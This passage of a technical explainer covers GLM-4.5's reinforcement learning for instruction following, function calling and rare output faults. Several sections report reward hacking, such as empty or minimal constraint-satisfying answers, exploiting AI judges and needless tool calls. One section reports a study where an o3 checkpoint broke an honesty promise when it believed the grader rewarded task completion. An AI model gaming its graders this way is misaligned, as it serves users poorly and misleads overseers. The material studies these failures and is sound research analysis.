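The note has exactly 30 words in two paragraphs, so it satisfies both rules. A weak critique model might also approve its tone, because "warm" or "warmly" appears four times. But nobody would want to send it, so a reward model trained on human choices would probably give it a low score.

The opposite failure can happen just as easily. A tender note of 41 words might score well with the reward model and pass the critique model's check for tone, but it won't fit on the card, and only a word count reliably catches that.

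*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well code and a language model could each pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke only "hard" constraints (length, format or keywords), code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the language model 31.5%. When it broke only "soft" constraints (style or content), code was correct 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. Using code for the hard constraints and the model for the soft ones gave 58.1% overall. Some of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because a checker got no credit when it scored both responses the same.

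### How a critique model can work

Zhipu's team doesn't describe its critique model. But three months later, several GLM-4.5 contributors published a model for the same job, which gives a good idea of what a critique model involves, even if GLM-4.5's was different.

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents this design. One model first breaks the instruction into a checklist of constraints. The critic then reads the response and, in a single pass, writes a short explanation and a verdict for each constraint. Earlier methods typically ran a large judge once per constraint, which takes a lot of compute when a training run scores many thousands of responses. The reward is the share of constraints met, as in rubric scoring with equal weights. The stilted note above would earn 0.67 if the critic failed it on tone and 1 otherwise.

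To train the critic, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write several critiques of each of 110,000 responses. Two other language models checked the critiques, and the team discarded the 11.3% that either model rejected. For length constraints, a program counted the words or characters, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to match the count. The team then took a majority vote on each constraint and dropped any constraint on which fewer than 75% of the critiques agreed.

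In a manual check of 353 constraints from the resulting training data, 96% of the verdicts were correct. The critic probably has a higher error rate than the data it learned from. Even with 96% accuracy, only about 82% of critiques with five constraints would be right on all five if errors are independent.

### The training curve and SysBench-ISR

The main published evidence for this feedback system is a single training curve. Zhipu's team ran GRPO on instruction following alone, and the reward and the SysBench-ISR benchmark score rose together. The team saw no "clear evidence of reward hacking" up to roughly 1,000 steps.

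Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *SysBench* to test whether chatbots obey system messages, the standing instructions that a developer sets before a conversation starts. It has 500 system messages, each followed by five user turns, and an average turn involves 2.4 constraints. In 22% of the turns, the user asks for something that conflicts with the system message, and the model should refuse or ignore the request. A language model judges each response against a checklist written by people. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with human judgments more than 94% of the time.

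ISR stands for instruction satisfaction rate, the share of turns in which the response meets every relevant constraint. For $m$ conversations of $n$ turns each, it is

$$\mathrm{ISR}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\prod_{k}s_{ijk},$$

where $s_{ijk}$ is 1 if the response in turn $j$ of conversation $i$ meets constraint $k$, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies these values, a response that meets two of three constraints counts for nothing. ISR doesn't penalize early mistakes more than late ones, however. If a chatbot fails only the third of five turns, its ISR is 80%. SysBench's stricter session stability rate, which counts only the turns before the first failure, would be 40%.

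The rise in ISR is evidence against reward hacking, because SysBench has its own prompts and checklists, and a policy that had only learned the quirks of its training checkers should have stopped improving on it. The run of 1,000 steps was also long enough for many kinds of hacking to appear, since the planted biases described earlier took between 116 and 478 steps to show up, although step counts are only roughly comparable between runs.

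But the curve can't show that combining three checkers limited reward hacking, because the team published no run with a single checker. The *GLM-4.5* report describes reward hacking as "mitigated" but doesn't include the comparison this implies.

The run also left out the other General RL tasks. When tasks share one set of parameters, a bad reward in one can damage another, as Zhipu's team found with its image models. The curve ends at roughly 1,000 steps. The curves for Reasoning RL come from a smaller experimental model, but the team doesn't say whether this one does too.

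A more basic problem is that SysBench-ISR and the reward measure much the same thing, so both could keep rising if the policy met more constraints while its answers got worse in other ways. SysBench doesn't measure the overall quality of an answer, though a nearly empty response would fail many of its constraints because they cover content and actions as well as format.

### Training with one kind of checker

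Peng and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that Zhipu's team didn't publish. They started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, a much smaller model than GLM-4.5, and trained it on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The reward is the average of two scores. Code gives 1 if a response meets all the hard constraints, and a reasoning model gives 1 if it meets all the soft ones. They then removed parts of this system and trained again.

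| What the reward checks | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, AI judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| AI judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| AI judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, Multi-IF adds several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints. The combination did best on two of these three benchmarks. Checking with code alone did worst on all three, and on CFBench it left the model worse than before training. This is partly because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft ones that code can't check.

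Rewards rose higher and faster when only the AI judge assigned them, but the resulting policies scored lower on IFEval and Multi-IF than the policy trained with both checkers. The researchers suspect that the judge was easier to hack. A steep rise in reward is therefore weak evidence that the checkers are reliable.

The combined system also raised SysBench-ISR from 33.2% to 54.7%, even though its training data had no multi-turn conversations. Practice with constraints therefore seems to carry over to system messages, which makes the rise in Zhipu's curve more believable. But the study isn't fully independent, because two of its authors, Juanzi Li and Bin Xu, are also listed as GLM-4.5 advisors. It also didn't use a reward model for overall quality, so it tests only part of Zhipu's system.

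### Meeting the constraint without answering the question

In the best-documented form of hacking in this area, the policy meets the constraint but neglects the question. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit and requires at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

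This can happen in released models too. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three AI judges rate how well responses answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 on one request. When the prompt for the same request also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but scored 2.00.

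They also compared three pairs of models from the open OLMo 3 family, before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's training mixed constraints with other tasks, so mixing alone doesn't seem to prevent the decline in answer quality, although other parts of the training may have contributed to it.

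Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five settings with a reward that checked only constraints. On average, the share of test prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the original model had already met the constraints, so having to meet awkward constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

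*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern by tracking response length. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with rewards only for meeting constraints. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, but the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some responses consisted of empty section headings.

### Making the reward depend on the answer

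Bayes' rule shows what a constraint-only reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The first term on the right is high when the response meets the constraints, the second is high when it is a likely response to the request itself, and the last is the same for every response. Constraint checkers reward only the first term. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," scores high on it but would be very unlikely if nobody had asked for five numbers.

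Yoon and colleagues tried an obvious fix on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding responses that were likely under the original model. The policy hacked that reward too, with long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. Their better method gives a bonus only if the likelihood falls within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is that of its response to the request without constraints. A response above the upper limit gets no reward at all.

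| Reward | Prompts with constraints met | Answer quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus a bonus for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints plus a bonus within the range | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The range preserved answer quality, but the model's constraint following improved only about a third as much. Some of the larger gain had no value because it came from responses that didn't answer the question.

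The same study tested the KL penalty, which GLM-4.5's training seems to omit. With a penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the share of constraints met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Restoring the penalty would therefore not have been an easy fix for Zhipu's team, and better rewards matter more here.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model to their constraint checks, which is closer to what GLM-4.5 uses. If a response met at least some constraints, they added 1 to its reward when the reward model scored it above 7, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. With a single constraint, a response that met it earned 2 if it scored above 7 and 0.5 if it didn't. A response that missed the constraint earned 0, whatever its score.

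| Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

IFBench tests constraints that don't appear in training, and AlpacaEval 2 tests ordinary chat. The reward model prevented most of the damage to chat, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Shorter training may explain some of the drop, because this run lasted 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically lasted about 2,000. Still, a reward model seems to do what Zhipu's team wants from it, while considerably reducing the gain in constraint following.

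AI judges can also protect quality. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge, answer quality was slightly higher (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3), but the model met slightly fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation.

Goldstein and colleagues instead made the task part of the constraints. Their prompts ask for a document with an outline, and most of the reward is for meeting requirements on what each section must discuss. A response with the right format but no useful content gets almost no reward. Training on these prompts didn't cause the collapse in length, and neither did training on a version without outlines that looked more like ordinary constraint prompts. Zhipu's taxonomy also includes content requirements, which may have helped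 GLM-4.5 in the same way. The size of any benefit depends on their share of the training set, which the team doesn't give.

All this makes Zhipu's design look sensible. But a small additional check would have made the training curve far more convincing. Zhipu could have removed the constraints from the test prompts and had a judge rate how well the responses answered what remained. Pyatkin and colleagues did this, and their trained model scored lower than the original.

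### Learning to please the grader

A policy may also learn, more generally, to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results are only a warning for GLM-4.5, because the o3 run trained general capabilities rather than constraint following, and the trend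 varied from task to task. But a policy with this tendency would meet constraints whenever it expected a check, so Zhipu's curve would look the same whether or not GLM-4.5 had the tendency.

### The finished model's scores

The *GLM-4.5* report compares the finished model with eight competing models from mid-2025 on three tests of instruction following: IFEval, SysBench and MultiChallenge. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, while MultiChallenge tests several skills at once in long conversations. The SysBench figure is again ISR.

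| Model | IFEval | SysBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 86.1 | 81.0 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 86.3 | 77.4 | 42.5 |
| Grok 4 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 89.8 | 79.0 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 87.8 | 83.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4 | 80.6 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 46.5 |

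GLM-4.5 is good at following instructions but not a leader. Of the eight models compared with it, six score higher on IFEval, four on SysBench and five on MultiChallenge.

Some of the score differences are too small to mean much. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score of 86.1 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference from GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance, but the difference from Grok 4 almost certainly isn't. On SysBench, all eight other models score within 2.3 points of GLM-4.5, and the standard error is at least 0.8 points.

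GLM-4, an older Zhipu model, scored 65.5% on SysBench in 2024, 15.5 points lower than GLM-4.5. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from Instruction Following RL, because the base model, the supervised data and the rest of the training also changed, and Zhipu's team gives no score from just before this stage.

### Constraints the model hasn't practiced

A model can also score high on IFEval because it was trained on the same types of constraint. IFEval has only 25 types, and developers often generate training data from the same list. Even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they haven't trained on. It has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1, which scores 87.4 on IFEval in Zhipu's table, scored below 50 on IFBench.

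Their training experiments show how narrowly a model can learn to follow instructions. A model trained on one range of numbers (20 to 40 sentences, for example) and tested on another (1 to 20) consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Adding more of IFEval's instruction types to the training data raised IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench.

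Zhipu's 151 constraint types should help with this, but that depends on how many of them overlap with the tests. If the taxonomy includes all 25 IFEval types, the IFEval score of 86.1 measures performance on constraints the model practiced in training. The *GLM-4.5* report doesn't give the overlap, and its general-chat results don't include IFBench, which had come out only a month earlier.

A later model, GLM-5.3, has scores on a less familiar test, Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark of 784 document-writing tasks. It scored 0.86 when each constraint applied to one section of an outline, but 0.60 when there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document. The second score was the lowest of the nine models in the main comparison. Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.95 with the outline and 0.84 without it.

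This may point to a weakness in Zhipu's models, but the ranking on the tasks without outlines is odd, with the small GPT-5 nano scoring 0.71 and the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 0.66. The AI judge is also imperfect. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.73 against human annotations.

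## Training function calls step by step and over whole tasks

A function call is a short text in which a language model names an outside program, such as a weather service or a booking system, and supplies the values that program needs. Software around the model reads the call, runs the program and adds the result to the conversation. This software can't correct a slightly wrong call, so one misplaced character can end the task. Function Calling RL trains GLM-4.5 to write these calls correctly, either by rewarding each call that matches an annotated answer or by rewarding only a completed task.

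### A template without escape characters

Most systems write function calls in JSON. JSON puts text between quotation marks, so every quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash, and a line break becomes `\n`. This hardly matters for the name of a city, but it does for code. Here is a call that saves a two-line Python program:

```
{"name": "write_file", "arguments": {"path": "greet.py",
 "content": "name = \"Ada\"\nprint(\"Hello\", name)"}}
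```

Zhipu's team instead puts the name and value of each argument between markers that resemble XML tags. In simplified form, with square brackets standing in for the real markers, the same call looks like this:

```
[call] write_file
[key] path [value] greet.py [end]
[key] content [value] name = "Ada"
print("Hello", name) [end]
```

The JSON version needs five escapes for two lines of code, and a long source file can need hundreds. *GLM-4.5* reports that the new template reduced escaping without making function calls less accurate, but gives no figures. The model learns the template during supervised fine-tuning, so it should already get the format right most of the time when reinforcement learning begins.

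### Rewarding one call at a time

For tasks with a clear procedure, the team annotated the correct function call at every step. The model sees the task and the calls from earlier steps, then generates the next response. If $a_t$ is its call at step $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the annotated one, the reward is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}1,&\text{if }a_t\text{ has the correct format and matches }a_t^*\\0,&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

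A match requires the same function name, the same parameters and the same value in every field.

The team's example of the template uses a weather tool. On June 26, 2024, a user asks about the next day's weather in two cities, one of them Beijing. Suppose the user had asked only about Beijing and the policy had generated these four responses:

| Response | City | Date | Format | Reward | Advantage |
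|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beijing | 2024-06-27 | Correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Beijing | 2024-06-26 | Correct | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 北京 | 2024-06-27 | Correct | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Beijing | 2024-06-27 | End marker missing | 0 | −0.58 |

Response B would fetch the wrong day's weather, and D might not run. Response C is fine, because 北京 is the Chinese name for Beijing, but it gets the same negative advantage as B and D.

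C even follows the instructions better than A. The tool's description specifies that the city's name should be in Chinese, but the team's example call doesn't follow this, perhaps because someone translated the example for English-speaking readers. If the training annotations contain similar mistakes, strict matching teaches the policy to disregard the requirements in a tool's description.

The formula also doesn't cover steps where the right response is a message to the user, such as asking which city they mean. The model can give such responses during training, but the report doesn't explain how the team scores them.

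### What strict matching gains and loses

A strict match leaves the policy very little to exploit. Padding and a confident tone don't increase the reward, and there is no AI judge to fool. Strict matching also penalizes every formatting error, which matters to developers whose software has to read the calls.

Exact matching also rejects some valid calls. *STAR* (2026) gives the examples of a paper size written as "a4" instead of "A4" and a call that omits an optional argument. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant search for "NYC" instead of "New York".

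A program can remove some of these differences before comparing the calls. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) converts each call into a set of named fields, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) also ignores capitalization and treats the text "123" as the number 123. Zhipu's team doesn't say whether it does anything similar.

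Fixed rules like these won't match "NYC" with "New York." *PluginEval* (2026) uses an AI judge instead, but the judge must use the human-verified call as the standard and can't accept a call merely because it looks plausible. That restriction is sensible, given the looser scoring method described in *STAR*. That method gave full marks to a valid-looking tool call when the model should have answered a question about San Francisco's airport directly, and a policy trained with it learned to make easy, unnecessary calls.

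### Exact match or partial credit

A reward of 0 or 1 can also be too sparse. If a call has eight arguments and the policy gets seven right, it earns no more than it would for nonsense. Several research groups have therefore compared exact matching with partial credit, with conflicting results. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) and the paper by Zhang and colleagues both report scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, but they average different parts of it. *ARC* (2026) uses other tests. This means scores can be compared only within a row.

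| Study and model | Exact match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolRL*, Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| *ToolRL*, Llama, 3 billion | 36.0 | 44.1 |
| *ToolRL*, Qwen, 3 billion | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Qwen, 7 billion | 84.8 | 82.6–83.7 |
| *ARC* | 27.9 | 24.9 |

Part of the explanation may be that the two teams gave credit for different things. Qian and colleagues rewarded each correct tool name, parameter name and value. Zhang and colleagues gave 0.2 for the right reasoning format and, in one version, another 0.2 for the right function name. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their model learned to collect these easy points without getting the whole call right.

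The losses from exact matching in *ToolRL* also had different causes in different models. After training with exact matching, the smallest model correctly refrained from calling a tool in 12% of the cases where none suited the request, compared with 56% after training with partial credit. Its accuracy on ordinary synthetic calls barely differed (76% and 78%). The Llama model correctly refrained almost equally often after either kind of training, but its calls were much less accurate after exact matching (52% against 74%).

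Partial credit has its own flaw, which *MATCH* (2026) calls credit leakage. Under the *ToolRL* formula, a weather call with two arguments can earn four points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. A call to a hotel-booking tool with the right city and date would earn three points, the same as a weather call with the wrong date, although booking a hotel room is a far worse mistake. *MATCH* avoids this by giving credit for arguments only if the tool is right.

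Exact matching still looks reasonable for GLM-4.5. The model is far larger than any of these models and was already trained on tool calls during supervised fine-tuning, so it should often produce the matching call by itself.

A strong model has the opposite problem, because many groups will consist entirely of correct calls and it will learn nothing from them. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of prompts produced a mix of rewards, even with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Once a model had solved a prompt in every attempt, it usually kept doing so, so the researchers saved compute by skipping such prompts for an epoch or two.

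### Reinforcement learning or imitation

Zhipu's team had the correct call for every step, so it could have used these calls for supervised fine-tuning instead. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model can work out its own reasoning before each call, because the reward depends only on the resulting call.

The measured benefit of reinforcement learning over imitation is small. With 5,518 examples, Zhang and colleagues reached 83.2% with reinforcement learning alone, 82.7% by imitating calls with written-out reasoning and 81.5% by imitating calls without it. Laskar and colleagues made a broader comparison, using six Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On test data from the same source as the training data, imitation was best in 15 of 18 cases. On data from other sources, GRPO was best in 29 of 54, but its average advantage over imitation was less than one point. Imitation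 followed by GRPO, which is closest to what Zhipu does, was rarely best in either comparison, although each stage had only half the data. Their GRPO runs also used partial credit, so the study doesn't test Zhipu's strict reward.

Training on annotated conversations can even make a model worse. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 700 multi-turn examples, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 22.7 to 15.9. Training on 700 single-turn examples lowered it only to 20.2. They suspect that an annotated call early in a conversation can be a poor choice that leads to problems later. They did only one run per dataset, but step-wise training may carry the same risk because it treats every annotation as the only right answer.

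### Rewarding the whole task

In end-to-end training, the model completes the entire task before it gets any reward. In some tasks, the user makes a single request that takes several function calls to fulfill. The team generated many of these from MCP servers (programs that offer tools to language models through a shared standard) and took others from open datasets with working environments. In the rest, the model also has to talk to a user simulated by another language model to find out what the user wants.

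For a task with $T$ calls, the reward is

$$R=C\cdot F_1F_2\cdots F_T.$$

$F_t$ is 1 if call $t$ has the correct format and 0 if it doesn't, so a single malformed call makes the reward 0. $C$ is 1 if the model has completed the task by the end of the exchange, and 0 otherwise. Fixed rules in the environment determine $C$ for some tasks and an AI judge determines it for others, based on the calls, the tools' outputs and any messages from the user. The team doesn't report what share of tasks uses each method.

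The team argues that step-wise training turns a task into a fixed sequence of steps, which is why it also trains the model end to end. In step-wise training, the model always continues from the annotated calls, so it never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. In an end-to-end rollout, it might search for a flight on the wrong date, notice the empty result and try again. If it then completes the task, training makes that recovery more likely.

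The agent also gets the full reward however it reaches the goal. It can find a booking by its number or by the customer's email address, and it can write Beijing as 北京 if the weather tool accepts that. *MUA-RL* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward, adds that it limits reward hacking because good formatting alone earns nothing. This is convincing when the environment checks the result, but less so when an AI judge does, given how often policies have learned to exploit such judges.

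### Sparse rewards and shared blame

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If any mistake makes the whole attempt fail, the model completes about 1% of its attempts. In a GRPO group of eight rollouts, all eight then fail 91% of the time, and the group provides no learning signal. Step-wise training would turn the same task into 20 separate prompts, most of which would produce a useful mix of right and wrong calls.

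Kuaishou's Klear team also combined the two methods to train a model with 8 billion parameters, using reward formulas almost identical to Zhipu's (*Klear-AgentForge*, 2025). The team added step-wise rewards wherever it knew the correct calls because rewards for whole tasks were too sparse. This shows that another group found the combination practical, but not how much each part contributes.

It is also hard to assign blame to individual calls. If a rollout has nine good calls and one bad one, GRPO gives all ten the same negative advantage. Rewarding individual turns as well, an obvious remedy, can backfire. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on TAU-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and passes if the database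 ends up in the right state.

| Training | Airline tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward, standard GRPO | 54.0% |
| Outcome reward, GRPO variant for multiple turns | 68.0% |
| Same variant, with intuitive rewards for each turn | 54.0% |
| Calibrated rewards for each turn | 69.5% |

The intuitive rewards included 0.3 for looking something up. But lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so the bonus was unrelated to success. The calibrated version gave no reward for lookups and deducted 0.1 for incorrect changes to the database.

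Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap between 68% and 54% to different learning rates. Each score also comes from only 200 conversations, so the difference between 68.0% and 69.5% could easily be due to chance. The results still show that the same outcome reward can help or hurt, depending on the rest of the training setup.

### Mistakes that aren't the model's

A simulated user can also cause a failure. If the user is supposed to ask for the same size in blue but asks for a similar size, an agent that follows the request will place the wrong order and get a reward of 0. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 4, playing the simulated user, occasionally answered as if it were the assistant, so they had to add an instruction against this.

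Zhipu's team knew about such problems, at least in testing. Under its modified prompt for TAU-bench, the simulated user must not invent information, replace "same" with "similar" or end the conversation before the agent has finished. The team doesn't describe the simulated user it used for training.

Crashes have a similar effect, because a good rollout earns 0 if the environment fails. *GLM-5* reports that, for the successor model, the team records why each rollout failed and discards those that failed because of a crash. If more than half the group is still valid, the team replaces the discarded rollouts with copies of valid ones. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

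### Why only one form belongs to General RL

Zhipu's team trained only the step-wise form of function-call training together with the other General RL tasks, because its output lengths and convergence speeds were similar to theirs. The team trained separate expert models end to end, then distilled them into the main model.

Rollout length matters because General RL finishes generating a batch before it updates the model, so one slow rollout delays the update. A single function call is about as long as a short chat reply, but Modecrua and colleagues allowed up to 40 turns and 45,000 tokens per conversation. An agent also has to wait for its tools.

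Tasks that converge at different speeds are hard to train together, even with unlimited hardware. If one task stops improving after 300 steps and another needs 2,000, a joint run must either stop too early for the slow task or keep training on the fast one for up to 1,700 more steps. That extra training gives the policy more time to learn to exploit flaws in the reward. The Klear team also trained its domains separately, because joint training can improve one task while another stalls.

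*GLM-5* no longer lists function calling among its General RL tasks. The model's agent training uses software repositories, command-line tasks and web searches, where a test or a known answer can verify the outcome. Zhipu may have moved away from matching annotated calls, but *GLM-5* doesn't state that Zhipu dropped the method.

### Results on BFCL, TAU-bench and CC-Bench

GLM-4.5 has the highest BFCL score in the team's comparison and is close to the best on TAU-bench.

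| Model | BFCL V3 | TAU-bench retail | TAU-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 60.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76.4 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 59.6 |
| o3 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| o4-mini | 67.2 | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Grok 4 | 66.2 | 76.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 77.0 | 48.0 |

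The lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on BFCL is only 2.6 points, and small details of the test setup can change scores by more than that. Liu and colleagues found that multi-turn BFCL scores varied by up to about 3% with the random seed and by 6–8% with how the software presented earlier turns to the model. A few extra instructions in the system prompt helped one small model about as much as reinforcement learning did. However, multi-turn tasks are only part of the overall BFCL score, and single-turn results varied much less.

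The TAU-bench scores depend on the modified simulated user. A simulated customer who gives accurate information and doesn't end the conversation early makes the test fairer, but probably also easier. The report doesn't make clear whether the competitors' scores come from the same setup, so GLM-4.5's near-tie with the two Claude models is weak evidence that it is equally good.

These results also don't show the effect of Function Calling RL on its own, because the team publishes no scores from before and after it. Agentic RL may have contributed to them, since the team found that training on web search and software repair also improved general tool use.

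For a more realistic test, Zhipu's team built CC-Bench, a set of 52 programming tasks in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Human experts worked through each task with each model over several rounds. GLM-4.5's tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 86.2% for Kimi K2 and 77.1% for Qwen3-Coder. The report doesn't define success, and a call can run without an error and still be the wrong one to make. In direct comparisons of finished work, GLM-4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on 40.4% of the tasks and lost on 50.0%, despite its slightly higher call success rate.

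## Training against rare faults such as language mixing and repetition

Pathology RL targets faults that spoil an otherwise good response, such as a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, a paragraph that repeats until the response hits its length limit, or a code block that never closes. Such faults often affect less than 1% of outputs, but at a million responses a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 broken responses.

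*GLM-4.5* reports that penalizing these faults during the other General RL tasks works but wastes samples because the faults are so rare. Zhipu's team therefore trains on a separate set of prompts highly likely to trigger them, as part of what it calls the final stage of post-training. The report doesn't give the size of this set, the detection methods, the penalties, or the fault rates before and after training.

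### The arithmetic of rare faults

If each response has the same chance $p$ of containing a fault, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one with probability

$$P=1-(1-p)^G.$$

The fault rates in this table are illustrative.

| Fault rate | Groups of eight with at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (ordinary prompts) | 4% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 30% (trigger prompts) | 94% |

Under GRPO, a penalty has an effect only if some responses in a group have the fault and others don't. If 0.5% of responses have the fault, 96% of groups contain no faulty response, so the penalty has no effect in those groups. If 30% have it, nearly every group contains both kinds of response.

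A rare fault gets a strong correction when it appears. If clean responses earn 1 and faulty ones 0, a single faulty response in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven have +0.38 each. But at a rate of 0.5%, the fault appears only about once in 200 responses.

Trigger prompts also become less useful as the model improves. Once the fault rate on them has fallen from 30% to 5%, only a third of the groups still contain a fault. The team would then need new trigger prompts to keep the model learning at the same pace.

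The obvious way to find trigger prompts is to generate several responses to many prompts and keep the prompts that produce faults. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are triggers with a fault rate of 30%, and the rest have a rate of 0.5%. Keeping every prompt with at least one fault in eight responses would select about 4,830 prompts, of which 940 are triggers. Requiring at least two faults would select about 810, of which 745 are triggers. Either threshold requires 800,000 responses, but the team could reuse rollouts from its other training. The team doesn't say how it found its prompts.

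### Detecting faults automatically

Simple programs can detect all three kinds of fault, but each makes mistakes.

| Fault | Simple check | Wrongly flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | Look for characters from another script | A foreign name, a quotation, a translation the user asked for | French words in an English answer |
| Repetition | Look for long word sequences that recur | A song's refrain, standard legal wording | A loop that rephrases the same thought |
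| Formatting mistakes | Look for unclosed code blocks and missing markers | A broken example the user asked for | A valid table with values in the wrong columns |

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) built a detector for switches between Chinese and English in mathematics. It first removes formulas, digits and Greek letters. It also ignores single letters, function names such as "sin", and groups of two or three capitals, which usually name points in a diagram. It still counts "Cauchy 方程" (Cauchy equation) as a switch, although writing a mathematician's name in Latin letters is not really a fault.

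Language-identification software can tell French from English, but its effect on training also depends on how the reward uses its output. *Think Natively* (2025) gives a response a penalty of 1 unless its reasoning and answer are both entirely in the user's language. *R3S* (2026) combines checks for language, repetition and format. A correct answer scores 1 if it passes all three, a wrong answer that passes all three scores 0.1, and any response that fails a check scores 0. If one check fails a correct answer by mistake, that answer scores lower than a wrong answer that passes.

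False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches every fault but also flags 1% of good responses. At a fault rate of 0.5%, 10,000 responses contain 50 faults and produce about 100 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the penalties go to good responses. At a fault rate of 30%, there are 3,000 faults and only 70 false alarms.

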